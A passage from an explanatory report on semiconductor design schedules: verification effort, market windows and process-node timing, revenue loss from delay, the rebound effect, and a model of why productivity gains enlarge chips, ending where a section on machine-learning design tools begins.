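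The evidence does rule out a very large reduction. The 1997 roadmap gives a historical growth rate of 21% a year for design productivity, which compounds to about 17-fold over 15 years. If companies had used all of that gain to save time, and every step could be shortened equally, a two-year project would have shrunk to about six weeks. Schedules for large chips did not shrink anywhere near that much, and the roadmap's planners never expected them to, since they aimed to cut the design cycle only from 12 months to 9.

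Some stages may have become faster without shortening the whole project. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Designs Getting Squeezed*, Anirudh Devgan, then a senior vice president at Cadence, said that longer manufacturing times could take two months out of a one-year schedule. Early design work and verification were also taking longer, which left less time for physical implementation in between. Faster layout tools would help a team cope, but the chip would still take a year.

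### Where the engineers went

From 2007 to 2010, the peak number of design engineers on a typical project rose by 4%, while the peak number of verification engineers rose by 58%. Siemens' *Part 4*, an article on the 2010 survey, describes these as changes in the median. The averages in Foster's 2016 paper give the same percentages:

| Year | Design engineers | Verification engineers |
|---|---|---|
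| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 2010 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 |

Most of the growth in verification teams came before 2014. SemiWiki reported that the number of design engineers had risen 50% by 2022 and the number of verification engineers 144%. It gives 2014 as the starting year, but the figures only make sense if they start from 2007. If so, the average project in 2022 had just under 12 of each, and its verification team had hardly grown since 2014. On processor projects, it is not unusual to have five verification engineers for each designer.

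Design engineers also do a lot of checking. In 2016 they spent 47% of their time on it. If everyone on the average project worked for the same length of time, verification's share of their combined effort would be:

**(11.6 + 0.47 × 10.5) ÷ (11.6 + 10.5) ≈ 75%**

The same calculation for 2007 gives 67%. These estimates are rough because they use peak staff numbers, and people join and leave during a project. Foster complained that he could find no reliable source for the common claim that verification takes 70% of a project's effort, but his own data give a similar figure. Verification's share of project time is lower, at 46% in 2007, 55% in 2016 and roughly half in 2026.

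### Why verification is hard to finish

Each storage bit that engineers add may double the number of states a circuit can be in. The small averaging filter described earlier has 32 bits of storage, enough for about 4.3 billion combinations. A simulator that checked 10,000 combinations a second would take five days to check them all. If the filter averaged eight numbers instead of four, it would need 64 bits, and the same simulator would take 58 million years.

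Engineers don't need to try every combination, because most of them exercise the circuit in the same way and some can never occur. Teams test a tiny fraction of the possible states and try to choose the ones most likely to reveal a fault. Narayan and Symons write that verification complexity in theory grows exponentially with design complexity. If the work had grown that fast, no company could have kept up by making its verification team 2.4 times as large over 15 years.

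Reuse reduces the work inside each block but adds connections between blocks. A chip with 20 blocks has 190 possible pairs, and a chip with 60 has 1,770. Many pairs never exchange data directly, but they may still compete for the same memory or depend on the same power supply. The deadlock in Meta's MTIA 2i came from this kind of interaction between blocks.

Blocks may also run on separate clocks, as they did in 88% of chip designs in the 2020 survey. A signal from one block can then change just as another block reads it, leaving a register briefly stuck between 0 and 1. Ordinary RTL simulation can't reproduce this fault, so engineers use separate software to search the code for signals that cross unsafely from one clock to another.

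Each of the main verification methods leaves something unchecked. Suppose an engineer designing the filter mistakenly stores the sum of the four numbers in 8 bits, which can hold values only up to 255. The sum can be as high as 1,020, so it needs 10 bits.

**Simulation** finds the mistake only if a test uses large enough numbers. If every input is 63 or less, the sum never exceeds 252 and the filter gives the right answer. Engineers often use constrained-random simulation, in which software generates random inputs within set rules. About 96% of random inputs to the filter would expose this mistake, so the engineer would find it almost immediately. If only one particular combination of four numbers triggered a fault, each random test would have a one-in-4.3-billion chance of exposing it. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015), an article on the 2014 survey, notes that constrained-random simulation works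 well on blocks and subsystems but does not scale to an entire large chip.

**Coverage measurement** helps engineers see what their tests have missed. Code coverage records which lines of RTL the simulator has run, and functional coverage records which situations on a list written by the engineers have occurred. Tests that used only small numbers would run every line of the faulty filter, giving 100% code coverage without revealing the mistake. Functional coverage would help if the list included a sum above 255, but an engineer who had forgotten about large sums when writing the tests might also leave them off the list.

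**Emulation** runs the design on special hardware, much faster than a simulator can. A team can start an operating system on the emulated chip and find faults that appear only after long runs of real software. In 2016, 24% of projects used emulation and about 30% built prototypes from FPGAs. Splitting a very large design across several FPGAs can be a major engineering project. Both methods run far more cases than simulation, but still not every possible case.

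Formal proof can miss a mistake if engineers don't state the right property. For example, a formal tool could prove that the faulty filter's output never exceeds the largest input, because losing the top bits of the sum only makes the output too low. The tool would find the mistake if the engineer also asked it to prove that the output never falls below the smallest input. On large circuits, a proof may need more time or memory than the team has.

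When a test fails, an engineer still has to find out why. Verification engineers spent 39% of their time on debugging in 2016, more than on any other activity. Foster points out that debugging time varies greatly between projects, which makes it hard to plan. Faster simulators expose failures sooner, but an engineer may need days to trace one to its cause.

Testing can reveal faults but can't show that none are left, so a team has to decide when to stop. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can reach its coverage targets, pass its formal checks and run its software in emulation, yet still fail in use. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that within two or three weeks his staff regularly find faults in the error handling of clients' designs, which he said were there because the designers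 had run out of time. He has a service to sell, but if he is right, many teams stop testing when they could still find more faults quickly. A team with better tools could use the time it saves to look for them.

### Projects that did get shorter

The best evidence that schedules did shorten comes from McKinsey. Bauer, Grawert and colleagues (2011) report in *Getting Mo(o)re out of semiconductor R&D* that five clients cut their development times by 28% to 46%, from a range of 16.6 to 47 months to a range of 11 to 25.3 months. Two of the five were developing manufacturing technology, not chips, and a consultancy is likely to publish its successes. Even so, some companies were clearly able to save a lot of time.

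The clients achieved them mostly by reorganising their work. They developed hardware and software at the same time, tested blocks before combining them, and removed bottlenecks between departments. This suggests that waiting and rework took up a large part of their original schedules. Bauer and colleagues also point out that a company could use a 33% saving in time and effort to develop three products instead of two.

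McKinsey Quarterly's *Improving semiconductor R&D* comes closer to comparing projects of the same size. One company used statistical models to plan 80 of its 209 projects, and these finished up to 10% faster than other projects of similar complexity. The company also took on harder work, since the 80 included all of its most complex projects. The improvement came from better planning and staffing, so it doesn't show how much time better design tools would save.

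Derivative chips, which are modified versions of existing products, should be quicker to design than new ones, but the saving can be smaller than the amount of reuse suggests. McKinsey describes a company that expected to reuse 90% of a chip and budgeted 300 person-weeks for the derivative. Statistical models estimated that it would take three to four times as much work, because the changes affected nearly every part of the chip and engineers had to test and integrate it again. If the company's budget was 10% of the original chip's effort, the models' estimate was 30% to 40%, which is still a large saving. The project finished on time after managers kept the original team together.

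Small designs are a less clear exception. In the 2014 survey, 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million gates achieved first-silicon success, compared with 34% of designs with more than 80 million. Small projects used fewer advanced verification methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer. Many of today's small chips also contain analog circuits, which are difficult to tune. The survey doesn't show whether small projects were shorter than large ones, but a respin can easily cancel the time saved on a small design.

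More frequent releases are weaker evidence of shorter projects. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year. That is at least six times the earlier rate, but these customers may be running several projects at once. Graham added that nobody was hiring enough people for the extra tape-outs. Foster, who had earlier argued that the productivity gap never happened, called the current situation "Productivity Gap 2.0".

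For a simple digital circuit of fixed size, design time has almost certainly fallen. The twenty Danish students designed their chip in a single course, using modern layout software and reused blocks. At Lattin's 1979 rate, drawing just one million transistors one by one would have taken twenty people at least 20 years. Engineers in 1979 would have needed far less time than that because they would have copied repeated parts, but they could not have finished such a chip in one course.

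## Why do chip schedules follow product launches and process generations?

Many companies can't start selling a chip as soon as it is finished, because it goes into a product with its own launch date or needs a manufacturing process that isn't ready yet. Finishing early is worth less to these companies, so their managers often set the deadline first and then decide how much the team can complete by then.

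### Market windows

A company that launches a new phone every autumn needs large numbers of finished processors shortly beforehand. A chip that misses the launch may have to wait a year for the next one. Other customers choose their chips at a set point while developing their own products, known as the design-in window. McKinsey's *IC Project planning with strict TTM window* describes a large chipmaker that was designing a microcontroller, a small processor with built-in memory, for an important customer. If the company missed the window, it would lose an opportunity worth $350 million a year in revenue.

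Cloud companies also plan years ahead. In January 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that cloud providers had begun arranging electricity for their new data centres five or six years earlier, but that the providers had also told him TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck (TSMC, 2026). An earlier chip would be valuable to these buyers, provided that a factory had the capacity to make it.

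A simple model estimates how much revenue a late product loses. Vahid and Givargis (2000), in *Embedded Systems Design*, assume that sales rise steadily from the day the market opens, peak after W weeks, and fall to zero after 2W weeks. A product that arrives D weeks late gains sales at the same rate as a punctual one, but the market still peaks on the same date, so the late product has a lower peak. On a graph, each product's sales form a triangle whose area represents its total revenue:

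**on time: ½ × 2W × W = W²**

**late: ½ × (2W − D) × (W − D)**

**share of revenue lost: D(3W − D) ÷ 2W²**

For a product that sells for 52 weeks, W is 26. A four-week delay costs:

**4 × (78 − 4) ÷ (2 × 26²) ≈ 22%**

If a company expects a chip to earn $100 million over one year of sales, launching four weeks late loses $22 million, and launching ten weeks late loses half the revenue. A chip that sells for four years loses only about 6% of its revenue from a four-week delay, so punctuality matters much more for short-lived products. Finishing four weeks before the market opens earns nothing extra.

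These large losses depend on the assumption that a late product never catches up. If its sales instead matched those of an on-time product as soon as it launched, it would lose only the sales from the weeks it missed, or D² ÷ 2W², which is about 1% for a four-week delay and 7% for a ten-week delay. The larger losses are plausible if a rival has already signed up the customers, but the smaller ones are closer to the truth if customers are willing to wait.

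The model also leaves out competition, quality and costs. *Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly* models two products competing for a limited market and weighs the revenue lost to a delay against lower production costs. Dacko, Liu and colleagues (2008) point out that a product can also arrive too early if customers and business partners aren't ready for it.

Evidence from real companies suggests that delays are expensive, though it covers many kinds of products. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* finds that 101 companies that publicly announced delays lost 5.25% of their market value on average. Some of that loss may reflect other problems that the announcements revealed to investors. *New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) cites a McKinsey estimate that companies lose 33% of after-tax profit if they ship a product six months late,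 but only 3.5% if they overspend by 50% on its development. If that is even roughly right, managers should usually pay for extra engineering to ship on time.

### Waiting for the factory

A chip designed for a new process node can't go on sale until the factory is ready. TSMC (2026) said in July it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as its coming A14 process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. A chip project takes about two or three years, so the factory's timetable is largely settled before most customers start detailed design.

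Engineers also can't design the whole chip first and choose a factory later. Each node has its own cell library, models of how transistors behave, and design rules that limit the widths and spacing in a layout. The factory may revise all of these while it develops the process, and a revision can force engineers to redo part of a layout.

The factory and its customers make test chips containing sample circuits and memory to find out how the process behaves in practice. By July 2026, TSMC's A14 test chip had reached close to 90% in device performance, and the yield (the share that worked) on a 256-megabit memory was also close to 90%. Customers were already taping out designs, some of which may be test chips, although TSMC plans to start volume production only in 2028.

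Wei said in January that customers need two to three years of preparation to use an advanced process fully, before they design a product for it. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress how hard it is to change suppliers. But the preparation he described was the same kind of work with test chips and provisional rules.

Customers also have to reserve production. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* reported in October 2021 that TSMC was fully booked through 2022 and that more customers were paying in advance. Capacity was still short in 2026, although Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reported that TSMC planned to start mass production of its 2 nm process, N2, at five facilities in the first year. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers'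 growth. A team that finishes three months early may still have to wait for the wafers and packaging it reserved.

If a team finishes an A14 chip six months before volume production begins, customers won't get the chip any sooner, but the company can send the design to the factory for an early trial run. Six months is about enough time for one respin if the first version is faulty.

A team that misses one version of a process can often aim for the next without starting again. The wait can be shorter than the gap between major nodes, because TSMC releases improved versions in between. It scheduled N2P for the second half of 2026, within about a year of N2. A13 is due in 2029, a year after A14, and its design rules are compatible with A14's, so customers can easily move their reusable blocks across.

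A new process node isn't always ready in time for a phone launch. In 2021 TSMC expected to start volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2022 and to receive the first revenue from it in early 2023. SemiAnalysis judged that this was too late for the 2022 iPhone and inferred that Apple had decided to stay with the 5 nm family. Apple launched the phone in September 2022, on its usual schedule, without a 3 nm chip.

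N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, just after that year's phone launch. Apple's first 2 nm chip, the M6, appeared in a Mac mini in August 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone*). A company with several product lines doesn't have to wait for its next phone launch to use a new process.

### Is a week still worth 1%?

Some chips have no fixed launch date. A company selling processors to many customers can release one when it is ready, but its competitors' chips improve while it waits. Managers can estimate the effect of the delay using the 2001 roadmap's rule that a week of design time is worth about 1% in speed.

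The rule follows from exponential growth. If performance doubles every 18 months, or 78 weeks, it grows each week by:

**2^(1/78) − 1 ≈ 0.9%**

A team should therefore keep improving its chip only while each extra week makes the chip at least about 1% faster. In 2016 Kahng and colleagues still used the rule to explain why DARPA's goal of cutting 100 weeks from a design project would be so valuable. At 1% a week, competitors' chips become 2.7 times as fast in 100 weeks.

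New processes no longer bring gains of that size. TSMC expects A14 to be 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power, and the two processes reach volume production roughly 130 weeks apart. The weekly gain in speed is:

**1.10^(1/130) − 1 ≈ 0.07%**

**1.15^(1/130) − 1 ≈ 0.11%**

Customers can instead run an A14 chip at the same speed as an N2 chip with 25–30% less power, which is equivalent to energy efficiency improving by 0.2–0.3% a week. So a week's delay in reaching a new process now loses about a tenth as much speed as the old rule implies. For customers who care mainly about energy, the loss is about a quarter of what the rule implies.

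Competitors also improve their chips through better architecture, faster memory and larger packages. If rival AI chips double in performance every two years from all these sources, they improve by about 0.7% a week. The old rule may therefore still be roughly right for products that improve that quickly, but it greatly overstates how much the manufacturing process contributes.

Speed is also an imperfect measure of a chip's worth. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors mentions a saying in consumer electronics that transistor counts grow exponentially while the product's value to its user grows only linearly. If so, a chip that is 1% faster earns less than 1% more.

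Extra design time is more worthwhile when competitors improve more slowly. Suppose four more weeks of work would make a chip 2% faster. If competitors' chips get 1% faster each week, the team should release the chip now. If they get 0.1% faster each week, the team should do the extra work, unless that would make it miss a launch date.

### From tape-out to deployment

A finished design can't earn anything until the factory has made it and customers have accepted it. The table combines the earlier durations for advanced chips with Wei's estimate of the time to reach high volume.

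| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the masks | 2 to 3 months |
| Processing the wafers | 14 to 20 weeks |
| Assembly and testing | Up to 6 weeks |
| From first tests to production use | 8 months for one of Meta's main ranking models |
| Reaching high volume after approval | 1 to 2 years |

Wafers take longer to make at newer nodes because they need more processing steps. SemiAnalysis estimated that a wafer spends about three months in the factory at 5 nm and considerably longer at 3 nm, which needs 30 to 35 exposures with extreme ultraviolet light.

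The first three steps take about seven to nine months in total. They can overlap a little, because the factory can start on the lower layers before the masks for the upper ones are ready. Customers then have to qualify the chip by checking that it works reliably in their own products. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) made this qualification a condition for saying that a node had entered production.

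If testing and software work take as long as they did for Meta's model, a chip enters service 15 to 17 months after tape-out, assuming no respins. Halving a 12-month design cycle would then shorten the whole project by only a little over a fifth.

Shipments then grow gradually. The one to two years Wei mentions begin when the customer approves the product, so a company may have a working chip long before it has enough of them to fill its data centres.

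### Fitting the chip to the date

If a project is running late and the date can't move, managers can remove features. The company designing the microcontroller did this after McKinsey measured its teams' performance on five earlier projects and forecast that the new chip would miss the design-in window by more than six months. No extra engineers were available, so the company split the work into two tape-outs. The first contained only the features needed to prove the concept and the technology, and the second added the rest. The company met the window and won the customer. McKinsey sells this kind of forecasting and chose to publicise a success, but the case shows that a customer's date can determine what goes into a chip.

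Removing features works only if customers can do without them. Arteris' *How to Calculate Late Time to Market (TTM) Revenue Loss, Part 1* argues that a chip isn't really on time if its maker has removed key features to meet the schedule. Managers can also keep the features and give up some speed or battery life by choosing an older process, as Apple did in 2022.

A team with time left over can add features, test more thoroughly or improve the layout, but few teams have it, since three quarters of projects in the 2024 survey ran late. Managers probably commit most of a productivity gain at the start, by writing a more ambitious specification that they expect the tools to be able to handle. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* describes teams that have to deliver much more in the same time or less, without a breakthrough in their tools. Specifications can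 also change late in a project, and Bauer and colleagues list such changes alongside overruns as a cause of angry customers.

The other option is to add engineers. According to McKinsey Quarterly, a study of more than 2,000 chip projects found that companies often drastically underestimate how many people they need and have to catch up later. But each new engineer gives everyone else another person to coordinate with. Vahid and Givargis illustrate this with a chip of one million transistors. One designer working alone completes 5,000 transistors a month, and each additional designer lowers everyone's output by 100:

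| Designers | Transistors per designer per month | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,100 | 24 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 16 |
| 25 | 2,600 | 15 |
| 40 | 1,100 | 23 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a team of 40 could take almost as long as a team of 10 when everyone starts on the first day. Suppose instead that 10 designers join a team of 10 that has worked for 18 months and has just over six months left. If the newcomers were fully productive at once, the project would finish about two months early. If they need three months to learn the design, and the original designers spend a fifth of their time teaching them, doubling the team saves only about three weeks.

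### When the date moves instead

Process nodes are an exception to this pattern. The roadmap defined a node by its content, a reduction of about 30% in the size of the smallest features. A factory that had achieved only half the reduction had not reached the node, so if the work took longer, the date moved. TSMC's 3 nm process started production three to four months later than expected from the timing of its 5 nm process. Wei blamed the complexity of both the process and the customers' designs.

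The 130 nm node also arrived later than planned. The 2001 roadmap put it in 2001, but memory manufacturers later reported that production started in 2002. Part of this delay came from the stricter definition of production, which also made the recorded dates for the 250 nm and 180 nm nodes a year later.

Companies also sometimes stick with an ambitious product. In the early 1980s, Apple tried to make major advances in hardware, software and manufacturing at the same time with its Lisa and Macintosh computers. According to Cohen and colleagues, the launch slipped by several quarters and Apple's share price fell to less than half its level in early 1983.

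A company may also have to delay a product because it doesn't work reliably. It can leave out a processor core or a video feature, but it can't sell a processor that corrupts data. Cohen and colleagues give the example of General Electric, which launched refrigerators with a new kind of compressor too early and had to recall more than a million of them.

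## Why would higher productivity enlarge a design instead of shortening the project?

A company with a fixed launch date gains little by finishing early, so it has reason to use better tools to put more into the chip. It is less obvious why a company that can choose its date would do the same. Economists have studied a similar pattern in energy use, where people respond to more efficient machines by using them more.

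### The rebound effect

The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in 1865, when people in Britain feared running out of coal. Some of his contemporaries thought efficient engines could do far more work without burning more coal. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas", according to Monthly Review. He argued that efficient engines would make the economy grow and so increase demand for coal.

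In the 1980s, two other economists, Khazzoom and Brookes, raised similar concerns about energy use. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, showed that efficiency gains can increase energy use in standard growth theory. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Energy Rebound Battle* explains that his result depends on how easily businesses can substitute energy for labour, capital and materials.

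The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that people use up by demanding more:

**rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving**

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient model would use 10 kWh less if nobody changed their behaviour. If people respond by using an extra 1 kWh, the saving is 9 kWh and the rebound is 10%. A rebound of 100% means there is no saving. Economists call a rebound above 100% "backfire", because the efficient machine then increases energy use.

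Most estimates of household rebound are far below 100%. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, reviewed more than 500 studies and reports and concluded that the direct rebound for heating, cooling and car travel in developed countries was probably under 30%. Economy-wide effects may often exceed 50%, but he had little confidence in those estimates. Sorrell thought rebound was most likely to exceed 100% when producers adopt a widely useful technology early in its development, as with steam engines and electric motors. Chip design tools resemble these cases more than home heating, since businesses use them to make a product with many uses.

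### From energy to engineering time

Time savings can rebound too. Binswanger (2004), in *Time-saving innovations and their impact on energy use*, concluded that time-saving devices may save households no time if the households respond strongly enough. For example, people may use faster transport to travel farther instead of spending less time on the road, as Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) note in *The Rebound Effect*. However, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell had no good data on how people use their time, so this part of the theory was largely untested.

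Suppose a team spends 50 weeks designing a chip, and new tools then double its productivity. The same chip would now take 25 weeks, so the expected saving is 25 weeks. If the team designs a chip twice as large and still takes 50 weeks, the rebound is 100%.

The 2001 roadmap's targets can be treated in the same way. With the planned 98-fold rise in productivity, a team could have finished the 2001 chip in less than four days instead of 12 months, a saving of 11.9 months. The planned saving was 3 months, so the rebound is:

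**1 − 3 ÷ 11.9 ≈ 75%**

This is lower than the 94% of the gain that went into size on the logarithmic measure used earlier. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell also define the rebound as an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when efficiency rises by 1%, which matches the logarithmic measure. That measure is better for very large gains because the saving in the simple formula can't exceed 12 months, however productive the engineers become.

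A constant schedule is not enough to show that a productivity gain went into a larger design, because the company may have cut its team instead. If productivity doubles and the company halves its team, the same chip needs half as many designer-weeks but takes just as long to finish. Engineering effort falls with no rebound. This limits the comparison with energy, since a household that uses less electricity pays less, but a chip company that uses less engineering effort may not finish sooner.

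Demand for chips is also less likely to level off than demand for heat. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from efficient heating to decline rapidly once rooms are warmer than 22°C. A chip company competes with rivals whose products keep improving, so a chip that was good enough last year may not sell this year. The company also designs a chip once and sells many copies, so an extra month of engineering can make every copy more valuable.

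Finally, the effect of better tools is hard to isolate. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless gain in efficiency from one that comes with changes in a product's price or features. New design tools often come with a new process node, which brings more transistors and harder layout rules. A design team that changes its plans may be responding to the tools, the extra transistors, or the harder rules.

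### A model of size and time

A simple model illustrates why a company might prefer a larger design. Suppose a chip's value rises with its size, S, and falls with the total length of the project, T, in weeks:

**value = Sᵃ × e^(−dT)**

Here a is the return to size, so doubling the design doubles its value if a is 1 and raises it by 41% if a is 0.5. The loss from each week of delay is d, which is 0.01 for a loss of 1% a week.

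The size of the design depends on productivity, P, the number of engineers, E, and the time they have to work on it:

**S = P × E × (T − T₀)**

T₀ is serial time, the part of a project that more engineers or higher productivity can't shorten, such as waiting for the factory.

An extra week of work makes the design larger but the chip later. The larger design raises the chip's value at a rate of a ÷ (T − T₀) a week, while the delay lowers it at a rate of d. The company should stop when the two are equal:

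**a ÷ (T − T₀) = d**

**T = T₀ + a ÷ d**

The best size for the design is P × E × a ÷ d, so if productivity doubles, the company should double the size and keep the same schedule. This is because an extra week adds the same percentage to the design however fast the engineers work. A team that has worked for 50 weeks makes its design 2% larger by working one more, whether it completes 200,000 transistors a week or 400,000.

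A rule from processor design gives a rough value for a. In *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, compared successive processors as if Intel had made them with the same process. The 486 had 3.1 times the area of the 386. New designs generally had two to three times the area of the previous one but ran only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on ordinary integer calculations. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calls this Pollack's rule and describes it as roughly a square root, so twice the area gives 1.4 times the performance.

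If a chip's value is proportional to its performance, a is therefore about 0.5. With the 2001 roadmap's loss of 1% a week, the best working time is:

**a ÷ d = 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 weeks**

The table shows what a company could do if its productivity doubled. It compares each choice with the original 50-week project:

| Working time | Size of design | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 2 times | 41% |
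| 40 weeks | 1.6 times | 40% |
| 30 weeks | 1.2 times | 34% |
| 25 weeks | Unchanged | 28% |

The company does best by keeping the 50-week schedule, but only by a small margin. Finishing ten weeks earlier lowers the chip's value by about 1%, which is less than the company would save on ten weeks of salaries for a large team, a saving the model leaves out. The model shows that companies may have little reason to shorten their projects, but not that they have a strong reason to avoid doing so.

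### How far to trust the 50 weeks

The result is close to the roadmap's 12-month design cycle, but this is no test of the model. The 12 months is a planning assumption, and the 1% is only a rule of thumb. Different inputs give very different answers:

| Return to size (a) | Loss per week (d) | Best working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 71 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 500 weeks |
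| 1 | 1% | 100 weeks |

A loss of 0.7% a week corresponds to competitors doubling their chips' performance every two years, and 0.1% is roughly the weekly gain now from new manufacturing processes alone. No company would spend 500 weeks on a chip. If a delay loses so little performance, the schedule must depend on factors the model leaves out, such as salaries and launch dates.

The return to size also varies. Pollack expected two processors on one chip to give about twice the performance of one, so a would be close to 1. Gelsinger found this near-linear gain plausible for servers that handle many separate transactions. But copying a processor core takes little design work, so engineers spend most of their time improving the core, where the square-root rule still applies. Some improvements to a core return more than the rule predicts. Pollack estimated that letting a core run two streams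 of instructions would add about 10% to its logic and could raise its throughput by more than 30%.

The best working time depends less on how much customers care about speed. If a chip that is 10% faster is worth only about 5% more, a larger design and an earlier launch are both worth less. Both a and d fall by half, and the best working time remains 50 weeks.

### What would shorten the project

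Higher productivity can shorten the project if the design has a fixed size. Extra circuits may not add value to a chip that only has to implement a fixed communication standard. Doubling productivity then cuts 50 weeks of work to 25. The Danish students' chip fits this case reasonably well.

A cap on size has the same effect once the design reaches it. Pollack expected power consumption to limit processors before manufacturing did. He calculated that if total power stayed constant, a chip's area would have to shrink by about 25% with each process generation. The number of transistors would still grow by about 50% per generation, compared with more than 200% in the past. The ITRS made a similar assumption in 2001 and held desktop processors at 140 square millimetres and server processors at 310. Its planners thought that extra logic would exceed the power limit and that extra memory would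 eventually not be worth its cost.

Such a cap rises with each new process, so it shortens projects only if productivity rises faster. At the historical rate of 21% a year, productivity grows by 46% in two years. If a process generation lasts two years, that growth is slightly less than Pollack's 50% growth in transistors, so the schedule would hardly change. A team that reaches the cap can also use the remaining time to reduce power consumption instead of finishing early.

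The productivity gap probably helped to keep schedules long. While the supply of transistors grew faster than productivity, engineers could almost always make a design larger. If productivity grew faster instead, more teams would reach the limit on design size and could finish sooner.

Schedules would also shorten if larger designs brought less and less benefit. The roadmap cites a 1998 article by Theo Claasen, a technologist at Philips, who proposed that a product's usefulness grows with the logarithm of its technology. Going from 10 million to 100 million transistors would then add as much value as going from 100 million to 1 billion. In the model, Sᵃ becomes ln(S ÷ S₀), where S₀ is the smallest design with any use. The best working time is now the one that satisfies:

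**(T − T₀) × ln(S ÷ S₀) = 1 ÷ d**

As productivity rises, the logarithm grows and the working time has to fall. The table starts with a design 7.4 times the minimum size, which makes the original working time 50 weeks when delay costs 1% a week:

| Productivity | Best working time | Size of design |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 weeks | Original |
| 2 times | 40 weeks | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 27 weeks | 5.4 times |
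| 98 times | 18 weeks | 35 times |

Even under Claasen's law, most of the gain goes into size, about 78% on the logarithmic measure in the last row. The roadmap's planned nine months for a 98-fold gain falls between the 18 weeks here and the constant schedule in the first version of the model.

Tools that reduce serial time affect the schedule much more directly. If a company removes six weeks of waiting from T₀, the best schedule becomes six weeks shorter and the design stays the same size. If each week of delay lowers the chip's value by 1%, the chip is then worth about 6% more. With a = 0.5, productivity would have to rise by 13% to add as much value.

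This applies only to waiting that doesn't depend on the size of the design. Preparing masks and processing wafers takes about as long for a small design as for a large one in the same process, but simulations and layout runs take longer for larger designs. Suppose the team spends 10 of its 50 weeks waiting for such runs, and this waiting time is proportional to the design's size. If new software made the runs instant, the team could finish the old design in 40 weeks. In the model, the team would do better to make the design 25% larger and still take 50 weeks.

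Faster simulators and layout software may therefore lead to bigger designs, just as more productive engineers do. Cutting a fixed wait at the factory or for an approval, however, shortens the project. McKinsey's successful clients fit this pattern, since they saved time mostly by reorganising their work.

### Did better tools make chips larger?

In the model, higher productivity causes larger designs. A rival explanation is that chips grew because factories kept offering more transistors, as Moore's law describes, and better design tools merely allowed engineers to use them.

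There is good evidence that transistor counts would have grown even without better design tools. Flamm describes how equipment makers, chipmakers and their customers came to use Moore's prediction to coordinate their plans. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors attributes the growth of transistor counts to smaller features and to customers who wanted more functions at lower cost. It doesn't mention design tools as a cause, and it says the industry had invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design technology.

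Much of the improvement in processors also came from manufacturing. According to Gelsinger, performance rose 75-fold during the 1990s, and designs that used the extra transistors accounted for a factor of six. That leaves a factor of about 12.5, close to the 13-fold rise in clock rates that he attributes to better manufacturing processes.

But a new process doesn't force a company to design a larger chip. Intel regularly moved an existing processor to the next process by shrinking its layout, with little change in the number of transistors. The shrunken chip used less silicon, and Intel could have kept selling these without designing larger ones.

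Instead, Intel made its new processors larger than smaller transistors alone would have made them. Gelsinger reports that the number of transistors in new designs doubled about every two years, while the area of the chips grew by 14% over the same period. Density therefore accounted for a factor of 1.75 and larger chips for the rest. Pollack's figures imply a bigger role for area. He estimated that density had doubled every 30 months but the number of transistors every 18. Over 90 months, the total would grow:

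**transistors: 2⁵ = 32 times**

**density: 2³ = 8 times**

**area: 32 ÷ 8 = 4 times**

These figures show that companies wanted larger designs, but they don't show that design tools caused the growth in chip area. Pollack attributes that growth to larger wafers and better control of manufacturing, which made big chips practical.

Plans for larger chips may also have led to better tools, as they did with Intel's investment in logic synthesis. Energy researchers face the same problem, because people who expect to drive long distances may choose efficient cars. Ignoring this makes efficient cars appear to cause more driving than they do. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite a study of car travel by Small and Van Dender, in which a simple statistical method overestimated the rebound by 88% in the short run and 53% in the long run, although other errors may have contributed. Researchers could just as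 easily overestimate how much design tools increased the size of chips.

Moore's law probably better explains why companies had room to enlarge their designs, and customer demand why they wanted to. But neither explains how they filled so much of that room with new logic. Without better tools, they would have had to hire many more engineers, use more memory and copied circuits, or design smaller chips. The tools were therefore necessary for much of the growth in original logic, even if they didn't start it.

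Transistor density has improved more slowly in recent process generations. As additional transistors become scarcer, future productivity gains could shorten projects more than earlier gains did. Companies can delay this by combining several chips in one package, which gives engineers more room than a single chip does.

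## Do machine-learning design tools bring better chips or earlier ones?

Machine-learning tools have sped up some design tasks and improved some layouts, but there is little published evidence that they have shortened whole chip projects. A new tool can let a team reach the same power, performance and area (PPA) in less time, reach better PPA in the same time, use fewer engineers, or use less computing. Reports often mix these gains, but a team that uses all the time it saves to improve PPA won't finish any earlier.

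Some machine-learning tools are optimisers, which look for a better layout or better settings for existing design software. Others are agents built on language models, which write code and operate the design software.

### How AlphaChip works

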